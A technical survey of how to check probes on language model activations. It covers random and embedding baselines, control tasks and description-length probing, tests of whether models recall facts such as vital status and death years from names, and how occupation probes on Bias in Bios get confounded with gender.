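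A probe can beat a word-count classifier just because the language model already represents related words similarly. The word-count classifier has to learn what each word indicates from a few thousand labelled passages, so it cannot use "midwifery" if the word appears only in the test set. The language model's input embeddings, the starting vectors h_0, probably place "midwifery" near "nursing", so a probe can generalise from one to the other. Averaging the input embeddings over the passage and training a probe on the result gives a baseline that has these similarities but no context. The average includes "George" and "Washington" but not that they form one name, and a linear probe can only add up the evidence from each. If a probe on a later layer does clearly better than this baseline, the model's layers have added useful information beyond the input embeddings.

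The model's layers might help the probe even before the model is trained. Random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a probe on the untrained model's activations can still recover much about the words and their order. If a probe scores higher on the trained model than on this baseline, training made the attribute easier to read from the activations.

Different ways of making an untrained model give different baselines. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia's weights from before training, and also replaced the trained weights with random numbers of matching mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained embeddings. That version is the stricter test for a biography probe because it isolates what the trained layers add to trained word vectors.

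Heap and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to trained and randomised models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe what activates each latent, then tested how well the descriptions predicted its activations. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and randomised models. These scores measure how easy a latent is to describe, not whether it predicts an occupation. But the latents from randomised models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, and a latent that responds to "hospital" could do fairly well on a nurse task. Anyone who reports such a latent should check whether a randomised model has one too.

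In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made the autoencoder partly random by fixing some of its weights at or near their starting values. On tasks that include predicting a profession from a biography, they trained a probe on the single best latent. The partly random autoencoders averaged 0.69 accuracy, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones and 0.50 for guessing. They attribute the partly random autoencoders' accuracy to some of the tens of thousands of latents matching a category by chance.

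The explanation is geometrically plausible. Their autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Among that many random directions, the one best aligned with any given direction is more than four times as well aligned as a typical one. Selecting the best of 16,384 neurons is a similar search, so the fair baseline is the best of 16,384 random directions rather than a single one. Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of comparison for compound words such as "social security" and found that the best neurons predicted them better than the best random combinations of neurons.

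A k-sparse probe also needs a comparison with an ordinary logistic regression on the full activation, to show how much information the k selected units leave out. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes on autoencoder latents did slightly worse than such ordinary methods on average across 113 datasets.

### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

The probe learns from labelled data, so a high score may reflect its ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure that ability. They probed ELMo, an earlier language model, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a fixed random tag, so "ward" might count as a verb wherever it occurred. No rule of language predicts these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy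 on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. The large network is much better at memorising random tags, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises them to some extent, since its 71.2% accuracy on random tags is far above chance with 45 possible tags. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

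The obvious control task for the Wikidata sets gives every name a random occupation. A probe can learn these occupations only for names that occur in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data by person already prevents the probe from scoring well by memorising names, so control accuracy falls to chance and selectivity is just the probe's margin over chance. A control task that assigns random occupations by surname is still useful if different people with the same surname can appear in both sets.

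*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to selectivity because control accuracy may not be due to the probe alone. Its probe prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier. The probe scored 74.48% on a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would rank it as the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests supported the opposite conclusion. The objection seems justified, because a probe must identify the word before it can look up the random tag, and some activations make the word easier to identify than others. Hewitt and Liang give the same reason for the difference between ELMo's layers. Selectivity is therefore best read as a property of the probe and the activations together.

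Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations, and count the bits. In the version that is easiest to run, the sender transmits a small first block of t_1 labels without any compression, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides train a probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is

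L = t_1 log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct label),

where the sum runs over all later examples and each p comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks. A label that the probe gives a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one at 0.5 costs a full bit. A probe that needs thousands of examples before it predicts well pays for every poor prediction along the way.

Description length separates real tasks from control tasks more reliably than accuracy does. On ELMo's lowest layer, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%), which would make selectivity negative. The real tags still took far fewer bits to encode (173,000) than the random ones (302,000). Another version of the method penalizes the size of the probe's weights instead, and the two versions agreed.

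Each block should contain new people, or the probe will shorten the code by recognising names. An uncompressed yes-or-no label takes one bit, but knowing that a sixth of the people are politicians reduces the average to 0.65 bits. A probe that had learned only this base rate would therefore seem to compress the labels by a factor of 1.5. Voita and Titov also mention a code that uses the class frequencies, which is the better baseline for occupations.

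All these methods address memorising, but none deals with correlated properties. A probe that detects hospitals instead of nurses would also be highly selective, because random labels break the link with both. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

A control can test whether a probe relies on a particular correlate of its label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn that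 early states succeed more often, but nothing else. The real probes exceeded this control's AUC by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The same design suits vital status, where the likely correlate is date of birth. One would shuffle the labels "alive" and "not alive" among people born in the same decade and retrain the probe. The retrained probe can still learn that people born in the 1880s are dead and most people born in the 1980s are alive. The original probe has learned something about vital status beyond the decade of birth only if it scores higher than the retrained one.

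## Telling what the text states from what the model recalls

When a passage stops at a person's name, a vital-status probe can succeed because of the words before the name, because of the name itself, or because the model stored something about the person during training. The preceding words and the name can hold several clues, as these invented passages show:

| Cue | Passage, cut at the name | Why it can mislead |
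|---|---|---|
| The word "late" | "a concert in memory of the late Ruth Adeyemi" | A word count also registers "late" in "a late goal by Ruth Adeyemi" |
| Verb tense | "the part originally belonged to Ruth Adeyemi" | The past tense also suits living people |
| Dates | "in 1975 the hospital hired Ruth Adeyemi" | She could be retired or dead |
| Era of the topic | "the best history of the telegraph is by Ruth Adeyemi" | The topic is old, but the historian may be young |
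| Age of the name | "Mildred Adeyemi" rather than "Kayleigh Adeyemi" | Some parents choose old names |

Only "the late" states that the person is dead. The other cues change how likely that is, and together they could produce a high score on people about whom the model has stored nothing. Testing whether a model recalls attributes at a name requires people whose names and surrounding text contain no clues to those attributes.

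### Models trained on invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, met this condition by inventing 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. Allen-Zhu and Li drew each attribute at random and independently, except that the employer determines the work city. A name therefore gives no clue to the employer, so a probe that recovers the employer from the model's hidden states at the name must be using information the model stored.

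In one study, researchers wrote a six-sentence biography for each person in a dataset, using about 50 templates for each sentence, and trained a small model from scratch on the biographies alone. The model memorised them almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the other half, where it answered only 9.7% of questions correctly. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always came directly after the name in the biographies.

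To find where the model stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on its last layer at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. The earliest position comes after the name but before any attribute. The table shows how well a probe there predicted the employer and how well the fine-tuned model answered questions about all six attributes. Always guessing the most common employer would be right 1.5% of the time.

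| Biographies of each person in training | Employer, probed before any attribute | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, in five different orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The order of the sentences determines which facts the model can use to predict the employer. If the employer always comes fifth, the model can use the name, birth date, birth city, university and major. It can then reduce its training error by storing something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help it answer a question that gives only the name. If the sentences are shuffled, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has to predict it from the name alone. Varied wording helps for a similar reason,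 because the name stays the same while the words around it change.

The probe does not seem able to memorise 100,000 employers by itself. If it could, it should have scored higher than 2% on the model in the first row too.

Given these results, a failed probe at the name does not rule out memorization, since a model can reproduce a person's biography word for word without encoding the employer in its representation of the name. Recall at the name should work better for famous people, whom many web pages describe in different words, than for the mostly obscure subjects of *Bias in Bios*. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because when Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some of the people varied biographies, accuracy also rose significantly for the others.

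### From the name to the answer

A model trained on ordinary text offers no such control over what it has stored, but one can examine how it gets from a name to an answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this for 47 relations, which include a person's occupation and the gender of a name. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model should predict "trumpet". Let s be the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o the final-layer activation from which the model predicts the next token. The layers in between compute o = F(s), where F is a complicated function that depends on the rest of the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues replaced it with

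o ≈ βWs + b.

The matrix W describes how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over eight example subjects, and b is the average of F(s) − Ws over the same examples. The constant β, which is greater than 1, corrects for W being too small.

This map comes from the model's own computation, whereas a probe is trained on labels, so it is harder to object that the map, rather than the model, learned the attribute. Its faithfulness score is the share of new subjects for whom its top prediction matches the model's. In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. It was much lower when the map started from the name's input embedding, so the early layers must add information about the person. Hernandez and colleagues could also run the map backwards to find a change in s that would make the model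 answer "guitar" instead.

The scores cover only the facts that a model gets right, which for GPT-J were 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples. They are also based only on the first token of the answer. High faithfulness therefore means that the model's correct answers are easy to recover from the name, but it is little evidence of how many people the model can recall facts about.

Knowing the depth at which this information appears helps in choosing a layer to probe. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained probes on some subjects and tested them on others, and found that the best layer was usually between 50% and 80% of the way through the model. A probe on an early layer may fail because the model has not finished retrieving the facts.

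Occupation and gender gave different results in a later test of 28 of these relations. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) used OLMo-3-7B to measure how strongly a name evokes an answer when the prompt doesn't specify the relation. They put each name into the prompt "{} is known for" and ranked the possible next tokens with a method that uses no information about the relation. Relations whose answers ranked higher tended to have higher faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

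The right occupation was among the top five tokens for only 12% of 821 people. When the model wrote freely about them, its text included a distinctive word from the occupation for 25%. So even when a model can state someone's occupation, the name may not bring it into the top five tokens.

Gender was one of the exceptions to the correlation. Its faithfulness was 29 percentage points higher than the ranking predicted, which Rohweder and colleagues attribute to there being only two possible answers. The result is based on about 19 names, an average of 9.5 per answer. It also concerns the gender a name conventionally indicates rather than recall of a fact about an individual. Vital status has two answers as well, so a linear map or probe could do well on it even if the model barely recalls from a name whether the person is alive.

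Rohweder and colleagues also found that the model confused obscure actors with better-known entities that had the same last name. A probe on surname tokens may therefore read recalled information about the wrong person.

### Predicting the year of death

The best-known evidence that names evoke dates comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They took 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, keeping at most the 350 most famous from each decade. They gave Llama-2 models each name with no passage around it, saved the activation at the last token, and trained a linear regression to predict the year of death. They scored it by

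R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true year, ŷ the predicted year and ȳ the average year. Always predicting the average gives 0 and perfect prediction gives 1. On people the regression had not seen, R² rose from 0.785 for the model with 7 billion parameters to 0.835 for the one with 70 billion.

With no surrounding text, the regression can't use context, but it can still use hints in the name. "Blanche of Castile" sounds medieval even to someone who has never heard of her. To measure how much such hints help, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with. He averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of regression on the averages.

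| Input to the regression | R² | Median error in years |
|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.50 | 175 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.70 | 133 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.78 | 95 |

The words in a name account for half of the variance. Averaging Llama-2's input embeddings over the name gave almost the same result, 0.52. The rest of the model's score depends on its later layers, which is consistent with the model identifying the person and retrieving information about them.

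The model seems to retrieve mostly the period. Differences between centuries make up 99.6% of the variance in this dataset, so a regression that always got the century right would have an R² of about 1. Within a century, the correlation between predicted and true years was no higher than 0.12 for any of the models. Barenholtz also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which record the words and links associated with a particular person. For the people who had such a vector, these reached 0.80 against 0.82 for Llama-2 7B, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favours the article vectors, because they already identify the person, whereas the model is given only the name. But it shows that a probe could predict death years this well from a person's association with, say, Tudor politics, without any stored date.

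The two papers differ on whether the model has something like a timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark left one century at a time out of the probe's training data and found almost no loss. For the 7B model, the share of other people whose predicted years were closer to a person's true year than that person's own prediction rose only from 0.129 to 0.133, where chance is 0.5. Barenholtz left out larger blocks, such as everyone who died after 1814, and R² fell to 0.19. These findings are compatible. The vocabulary of the eighteenth century overlaps with that of the seventeenth and nineteenth, so a probe can fill a one-century gap fairly easily, but it has nothing to guide it beyond the periods it was trained on.

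A median error of 95 years is far too large for inferring vital status, since a difference of a few years can determine whether someone born in 1935 is still alive. Everyone in the dataset is also dead, so a probe trained on it is never trained to distinguish the dead from the living.

### Alive, or only recent?

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, probed Llama-3.1-8B for vital status, using 1,000 dead and 1,000 living people. They gave the model the prompt "Tell me something about" followed by a name, and trained a linear probe on the final token. The probe classified almost 100% of the test people correctly. When the prompt instead told the model to be the person ("You are" and the name), accuracy levelled off at about 85%. The people and labels were the same, so the probe's accuracy depends on the prompt as well as on what the model has stored.

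Accuracy was nearly perfect, but Bai and colleagues do not describe matching the living and dead people by birth year. A rule based on birth year might have done well, even though the dead people were not all from the distant past. Only 233 of them had died early enough for a second experiment, which needed deaths well before the model's training cutoff.

Suppose a test set has 500 living and 500 dead people, the same balance as in the vital-status set of Gurnee and colleagues. A simple rule labels everyone born before 1940 as dead and everyone else as alive, while a probe classifies the same people from the model's activations.

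| Born | Living | Dead | Rule, correct | Probe, living correct | Probe, dead correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1920 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| 1920–1939 | 50 | 120 | 120 | 20 | 108 |
| 1940–1959 | 150 | 50 | 150 | 141 | 20 |
| 1960 or later | 300 | 30 | 300 | 297 | 14 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 870 | 458 | 442 |

The rule scores 87% and the probe 90%. On a subset of 260 people, with equal numbers of living and dead people born in each period, the rule would score 50%. If the probe's error rates stayed the same, it would get about 176 people right, or 68%. So the probe has found something beyond the period of birth, and more than its three-point lead on the full set suggests. But 90% greatly overstates how well it can tell a living person from a dead one of the same age.

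The 68% figure might understate what the activations contain. A probe trained on the full set learns to rely on the period because period predicts vital status for most people. Training the probe on matched people, as well as testing it on them, could bring out a weaker signal of vital status. A real test should match birth years more closely than this example does, because the dead people in a twenty-year band will tend to be the older ones.

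Even after matching by birth year, a probe may detect that someone is associated with recent events, because living people keep giving interviews and appearing in the news. Separating recency from vital status requires cases where the two conflict, such as a footballer who retired in 1985 and is still alive, or a singer who died at the height of her fame shortly before the training data ended. Barenholtz recommends tests of this kind, using items whose date differs from what their names and associations suggest.

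The second experiment by Bai and colleagues removes some of these confounds. They added a year to the prompt, between 1 and 30 years before or after the person's death, and trained a separate probe for each distance. Each probe had 466 examples from 233 people, which suggests that every person appeared once as alive and once as dead. If so, a probe that used only the person's identity would do no better than chance, and it would have to relate the person to the year to improve on that. Accuracy fell as the year approached the person's death, as one would expect if the activations encode only roughly when the person lived.

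Bai and colleagues conclude that the model has no precise representation of the year of death. That seems too strong, because when they asked the model directly, it gave the right year about 91% of the time. The model had stored many of the exact years. It may retrieve them only when a question requires them, or hold them in a form that a linear probe at the probed token can't use.

### Checks that separate the explanations

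Each explanation for a high vital-status score predicts a different pattern of results when the researcher changes the names or the people:

| Check | If the probe uses the preceding text | If it uses the person's period | If it uses a stored fact about the death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the name alone | Falls to chance | Holds up | Holds up |
| Put an invented name in the same passage | Holds up | Falls, unless the text or name suggests a period | Falls to chance |
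| Match living and dead people by birth year | Holds up if the text states the death | Falls towards chance | Holds up |
| Compare deaths just before and just after the training data end | No difference, if the text predates both | No difference | Separates the two groups |

**Name alone against name in context.** Gurnee and Tegmark compared probe scores for names alone and names with added text, testing death years and other dates and places. Adding a question asking for the relevant fact made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Irrelevant text can therefore interfere with recall, so a passage may lower a score even if the probe does not rely on what the passage states. To allow for this, the comparison should also include each name in a passage unrelated to the person.

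A probe's score on passages with invented names shows how well it can predict from the passage and the style of the name, without recall. Bai and colleagues describe no such test for vital status. The names need to be chosen carefully, because an invented person called Ellingsen may cause the model to retrieve facts about a real one.

Another approach keeps real names and separates the people the model recognises from those it doesn't. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures recognition with an open question about the person. The question includes their role, affiliation and field to distinguish them from namesakes, and the answer earns credit only for specific facts not in the question. If a vital-status probe does as well on people the model doesn't recognise as on those it does, the probe is probably not using recall.

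The year-by-year probes of Bai and colleagues come close to matching people by birth year, because they compare each person with the same person at another date. Their main probe was almost 100% accurate, and it would be worth repeating on groups matched by birth year.

One test compares people who died in the few years before a model's training cutoff with people who died in the few years after it. The groups should be similar in age, health and fame, but only the first group's obituaries can be in the training text. If the probe labels the first group dead and the second alive, birth year and general recency are unlikely explanations. Bai and colleagues do not describe a test like this either.

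This test is still needed when the prompt gives a specific date. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) uses prompts of the form "As of 1 July 2026, {s} is alive/dead" to filter a set of questions about where people died, since about 40% of the questions concern people who are still alive. It draws 16 answers and treats the person as alive only if all 16 agree. The date determines which answer is correct, but the model would still have to guess from the person's age for deaths after its training cutoff.

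A probe that passes the cutoff test might still only detect whether the model has stored information about a person's death, and label everyone else alive. It would then be right about most living celebrities but wrong about obscure people from the nineteenth century. Testing it on obscure people born before 1900, using text without dates, would reveal this.

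## Keeping occupation apart from gender

An occupation probe can succeed by detecting gender, just as a vital-status probe can succeed by detecting when someone was born. According to Prost and colleagues' corrected counts, about 91% of the nurses in *Bias in Bios* are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. On a test with equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, a probe that labels every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon would be right 88% of the time. A gender probe that detects only occupation would also score 88%, because both probes are right only about the female nurses and male surgeons.

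A trained probe is more likely to combine gender with other evidence. Suppose nurses and surgeons are equally common and the rest of a biography fits both equally well. The word "she" then multiplies the odds of "nurse" by 0.91/0.15, or about six, which raises its probability to 86%, while "he" lowers it to about 10%. If a female surgeon's biography otherwise favours "surgeon" by four to one, and the probe treats the two kinds of evidence as independent, "she" shifts the odds to about three to two in favour of "nurse" and the probe misclassifies her. It would classify a man with the same biography correctly. Using gender this way reduces total errors, so the probe tends to learn it in training, but the remaining errors fall mostly on female surgeons and male nurses.

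### The true positive rate gap

De-Arteaga and colleagues measured this effect with the true positive rate (TPR), the share of an occupation's members whom a classifier identifies correctly. They calculated it separately for women and men and took the difference:

TPR(g, y) = P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y)

Gap(g, y) = TPR(g, y) − TPR(g′, y)

Here Y is the person's occupation, Ŷ is the predicted occupation, G is the person's gender, and g′ is the other gender.

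Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in their test set. A classifier trained on word counts found 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones, so the gap for women was −16.5 percentage points. For every 1,000 surgeons, this gives:

- Women found: 146 × 0.545 = 79.6
- Men found: 854 × 0.71 = 606.3
- Women's share of the surgeons found: 79.6/(79.6 + 606.3) = 11.6%

A recruiter who searched for surgeons with this classifier would therefore see a smaller share of women than the dataset contains. The classifier multiplies the ratio of women to men by the ratio of their true positive rates, which is 0.77 here. If each round started from the people found in the previous one, five rounds at these rates would reduce women's share to about 4%. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this process and let the gap widen as the share fell.

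They repeated the measurement for all 28 occupations and three kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Correlation of women's TPR gap with their share of the occupation | Same, after scrubbing | Predictions changed by swapping gender words | Accuracy at predicting gender from scrubbed, balanced text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% | 65.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% | not reported |
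| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% | 68.2% |

The correlations show that the classifiers tended to favour whichever gender was more common in an occupation, but not how large the gaps between genders were. Removing the gender words narrowed the gaps with little loss of accuracy, but the pattern across occupations remained.

In the swap test, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and exchanged words such as "he" and "she", leaving everything else the same. The word-count classifier had mislabelled some male paralegals as attorneys and some female rappers as models. It labelled these paralegals correctly when their biographies used "she", and these rappers correctly when theirs used "he". The test measures the effect of the gender words. It can't show what the classifier would have predicted for a person of the other gender, who might have written a different biography.

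### Gender in the remaining words

A gender classifier could score above 50% on scrubbed biographies by recognising female-dominated occupations. To prevent this, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained theirs on the biographies of 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations. The accuracies in the table therefore reflect differences between women's and men's biographies within the same occupations. Women and men might describe themselves differently, or specialise in different things.

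The recurrent network assigns each word an attention weight, which determines how much the word contributes to the network's summary of the text. When De-Arteaga and colleagues added up these weights for the gender classifier, the words with the highest totals were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". An occupation classifier trained on scrubbed text gave these words more weight than one trained on the original text, which suggests that it used them as substitutes for the missing pronouns.

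The classifier also gave extra weight to "she" in the test biographies, even though scrubbing had removed the word from the training text. Its input was pretrained word vectors, in which "she" is probably close to words like "woman". A probe on a language model could do the same, so scrubbing only the training text is not enough to stop it from responding to pronouns.

Too many words correlate with gender to delete them all, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found when they plotted the correlation for each word in the vocabulary. Some of these words are also evidence of the occupation. In a physician's biography, "women" may refer to her patients, and deleting it would remove information about her work.

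Deleting more words can still help. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, started from biographies without pronouns and looked in the dataset's vocabulary for words whose vectors in BERT, an older language model, were close to those of "he" or "she". They deleted the 75 closest and trained BERT to predict occupations from the remaining text. The gap between women and men narrowed in every occupation. However, a list based on similarity to pronouns is likely to miss words only weakly associated with gender, and many such words together can still reveal it.

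### A biased classifier or a model that represents gender

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their classifiers to predict occupations. The word-count classifier does not use a language model, and the recurrent network learned its internal states from the occupation labels. The classifiers' gaps show that gender is a useful shortcut in this dataset, but provide little evidence about the features of a model trained on general text.

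In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained a linear occupation classifier on the activations of RoBERTa, a pretrained model that reads text in both directions, without changing the model. With the original training data, the gap between women and men averaged 11.0 points, ignoring which gender it favoured. When they discarded biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the average fell to 5.8 points. The gap's correlation with women's share of the occupation fell from 0.84 to 0.16, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%. The activations were the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the classifier.

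They also measured how easily a linear probe could recover gender from the activations, using the description length method of Voita and Titov. The result is a compression ratio, and higher values mean gender is easier to recover. A ratio of 10 means the gender labels take a tenth of the bits they would need without the activations. The biographies used for the probe were balanced by gender within each occupation, so knowing the occupation could not help predict gender.

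Pretrained RoBERTa had a ratio of 10.1, compared with 5.6 for the same network with random weights. Pretraining therefore made gender easier to recover, but much of the gender information was recoverable without it, presumably because the text contains pronouns. After Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model to predict occupations, the ratio fell to 4.1, below that of the random network.

They then repeated the fine-tuning on altered versions of the data. Finally, they froze each fine-tuned model and trained a new occupation classifier on it with the original data:

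| Data used for fine-tuning | Gender compression | Average gap, points | Average gap with new classifier | Correlation of gap with women's share | Correlation with new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Balanced by repeating biographies | 8.5 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Balanced by discarding biographies | 3.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

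The model trained on the smaller balanced set made the least biased predictions, but its activations still contained gender in an easily recoverable form, and the new classifier learned to use it again. The scrubbed model's gap hardly changed when its classifier was replaced, which suggests that scrubbing had altered the model itself. Across all the fine-tuned models, compression explained 5% of the variation in the total gap before the classifier was replaced and 45% afterwards. A gender probe is therefore a poor guide to a classifier's current gap, but a better guide to the gap that another classifier might develop from the same activations.

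Prost and colleagues' results fit this account. They trained occupation classifiers on word vectors, then predicted gender from the last layer before the output. The gender predictions were 86% accurate with ordinary vectors and 68% accurate with scrubbed text, while the average gap fell from 9.1 to 7.0 points. The 68% is only about 5 points better than guessing gender from occupation alone, which would be right about 63% of the time by their own counts, and they do not mention balancing the data for this test.

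Prost and colleagues also tried removing the gender component from the vectors of supposedly neutral words while keeping it in words such as "she". This widened the gap to 11.9 points and raised gender-prediction accuracy to 88%. About 95% of the words in a biography count as neutral, and their small, inconsistent gender components had been obscuring the clear signal from the pronouns. When they removed the component from every word instead, the gap was 6.9 points and gender-prediction accuracy was 66%, with almost no loss in occupation accuracy.

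Baksi and colleagues tested whether associations from pretraining determine the gap after fine-tuning. Women's share of an occupation in the fine-tuning data predicted the gap better than how strongly BERT associated the occupation with "she" or "he" before fine-tuning. Adding random noise to BERT's word vectors before fine-tuning made little difference. These results suggest that a gap in a fine-tuned classifier mostly reflects the fine-tuning data and is weak evidence about the pretrained model.

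### Measurements on other language models

How easily gender can be recovered also depends on the layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied the description length method to *Bias in Bios* at every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and JINA, a model used for document search. In each model, gender became harder to recover over most of the layers, until it was clearly harder to recover than from a randomly initialised network. It then became easier, and was easiest at the last layer. Someone who probed only a late middle layer might wrongly conclude that the model discards gender.

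Zakizadeh and Pilehvar define a layer as biased if gender is significantly easier to recover from it than from a random network. This definition is too broad, since a model that correctly tracks whom "she" refers to would count as biased. They do distinguish activations from behaviour, and report that some methods for reducing bias in a model's output increased the gender information inside the model.

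An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, studied four more recent models, including Llama-3.1-8B. To find a gender direction, they averaged each model's activations for nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", over thousands of sentences, and took the direction along which the pairs differed most. They then placed 470 first names in the same set of sentences and measured how far each name's activation lay along that direction. For Llama, this measurement alone predicted the gender usually associated with a name with 75.2% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for the whole activation and 47.1% for a random direction. Many of the names were ambiguous, which limits the achievable accuracy.

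A name's position along this direction also depended on the occupation in the text. The word "nurse" made the name's activation more feminine, and "comedian" made it more masculine. The two attributes can therefore mix inside the model, so a gender probe at the name may partly detect occupation even if its training data were balanced.

To test how names affect predictions, An and colleagues put different names into the same biographies and asked the models for the occupation, using more than 12 million prompts. The models generally correctly identified female-dominated occupations more often when the name was feminine, and male-dominated occupations more often when it was masculine. But a name's position along the gender direction was only weakly related to these differences, so An and colleagues do not consider that position a reliable way to detect bias.

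*Bias in Bios* results for prompted models are hard to interpret without the number of people in each group. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1 identified the occupations of 69.2% of the men and 76.4% of the women in a reduced version of the dataset. Women may be more common in the occupations that are easier to predict, so this difference does not show a bias towards women. The paper gives a TPR gap of 6.1 points, but a root mean square gap of 28.5. The second figure is the square root of the average squared gap across occupations, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel.

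Chance can account for a large part of a figure like 28.5 if the groups are small. Suppose an occupation has ten women and ten men in the test set, and the model has a 70% chance of classifying each person correctly. The root mean square gap is then about 20 points, even though the model treats both groups alike.

A model may infer a gender when the text doesn't indicate one. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, prompted four successive versions of OLMo 3 7B for stories about workers, giving only the occupation and education. The odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after the first stage of further training as after pretraining alone, and 3.1 times as high after the last stage. The stereotypes about particular occupations remained. They studied stories rather than activations, but their results suggest that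 a gender probe on scrubbed text could detect a gender the model has inferred. That inference may differ between a pretrained model and a chat model built from it.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) measures gender recognition separately from default assumptions about gender. The larger models it tested recognised gender with 87–89% accuracy under both prompt formats. Their default associations were male in 54.2% of cases for Llama 3.1-8B, the lowest share, and 63.6% for Llama 3.3-70B, the highest. High accuracy at recognising gender therefore doesn't show which gender a model will assume by default.

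There is also experimental evidence that these associations come from the training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) swapped the pronouns in training documents that mention stereotyped professions. Models normally do better on sentences that fit a stereotype than on sentences that contradict it, and the swaps reduced this difference at both model sizes tested.

### Balancing, subgroup scores and swaps

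The first remedy is to train the probe on equal numbers of women and men within each occupation. Balancing only the overall totals would leave most of the nurses female and most of the surgeons male. With balance inside each occupation, "she" alone is no longer evidence for "nurse", but it can still help in combination with other words. If the word "children" appears more often in women's biographies than in men's in every occupation, a teacher probe might give that word a different weight depending on gender.

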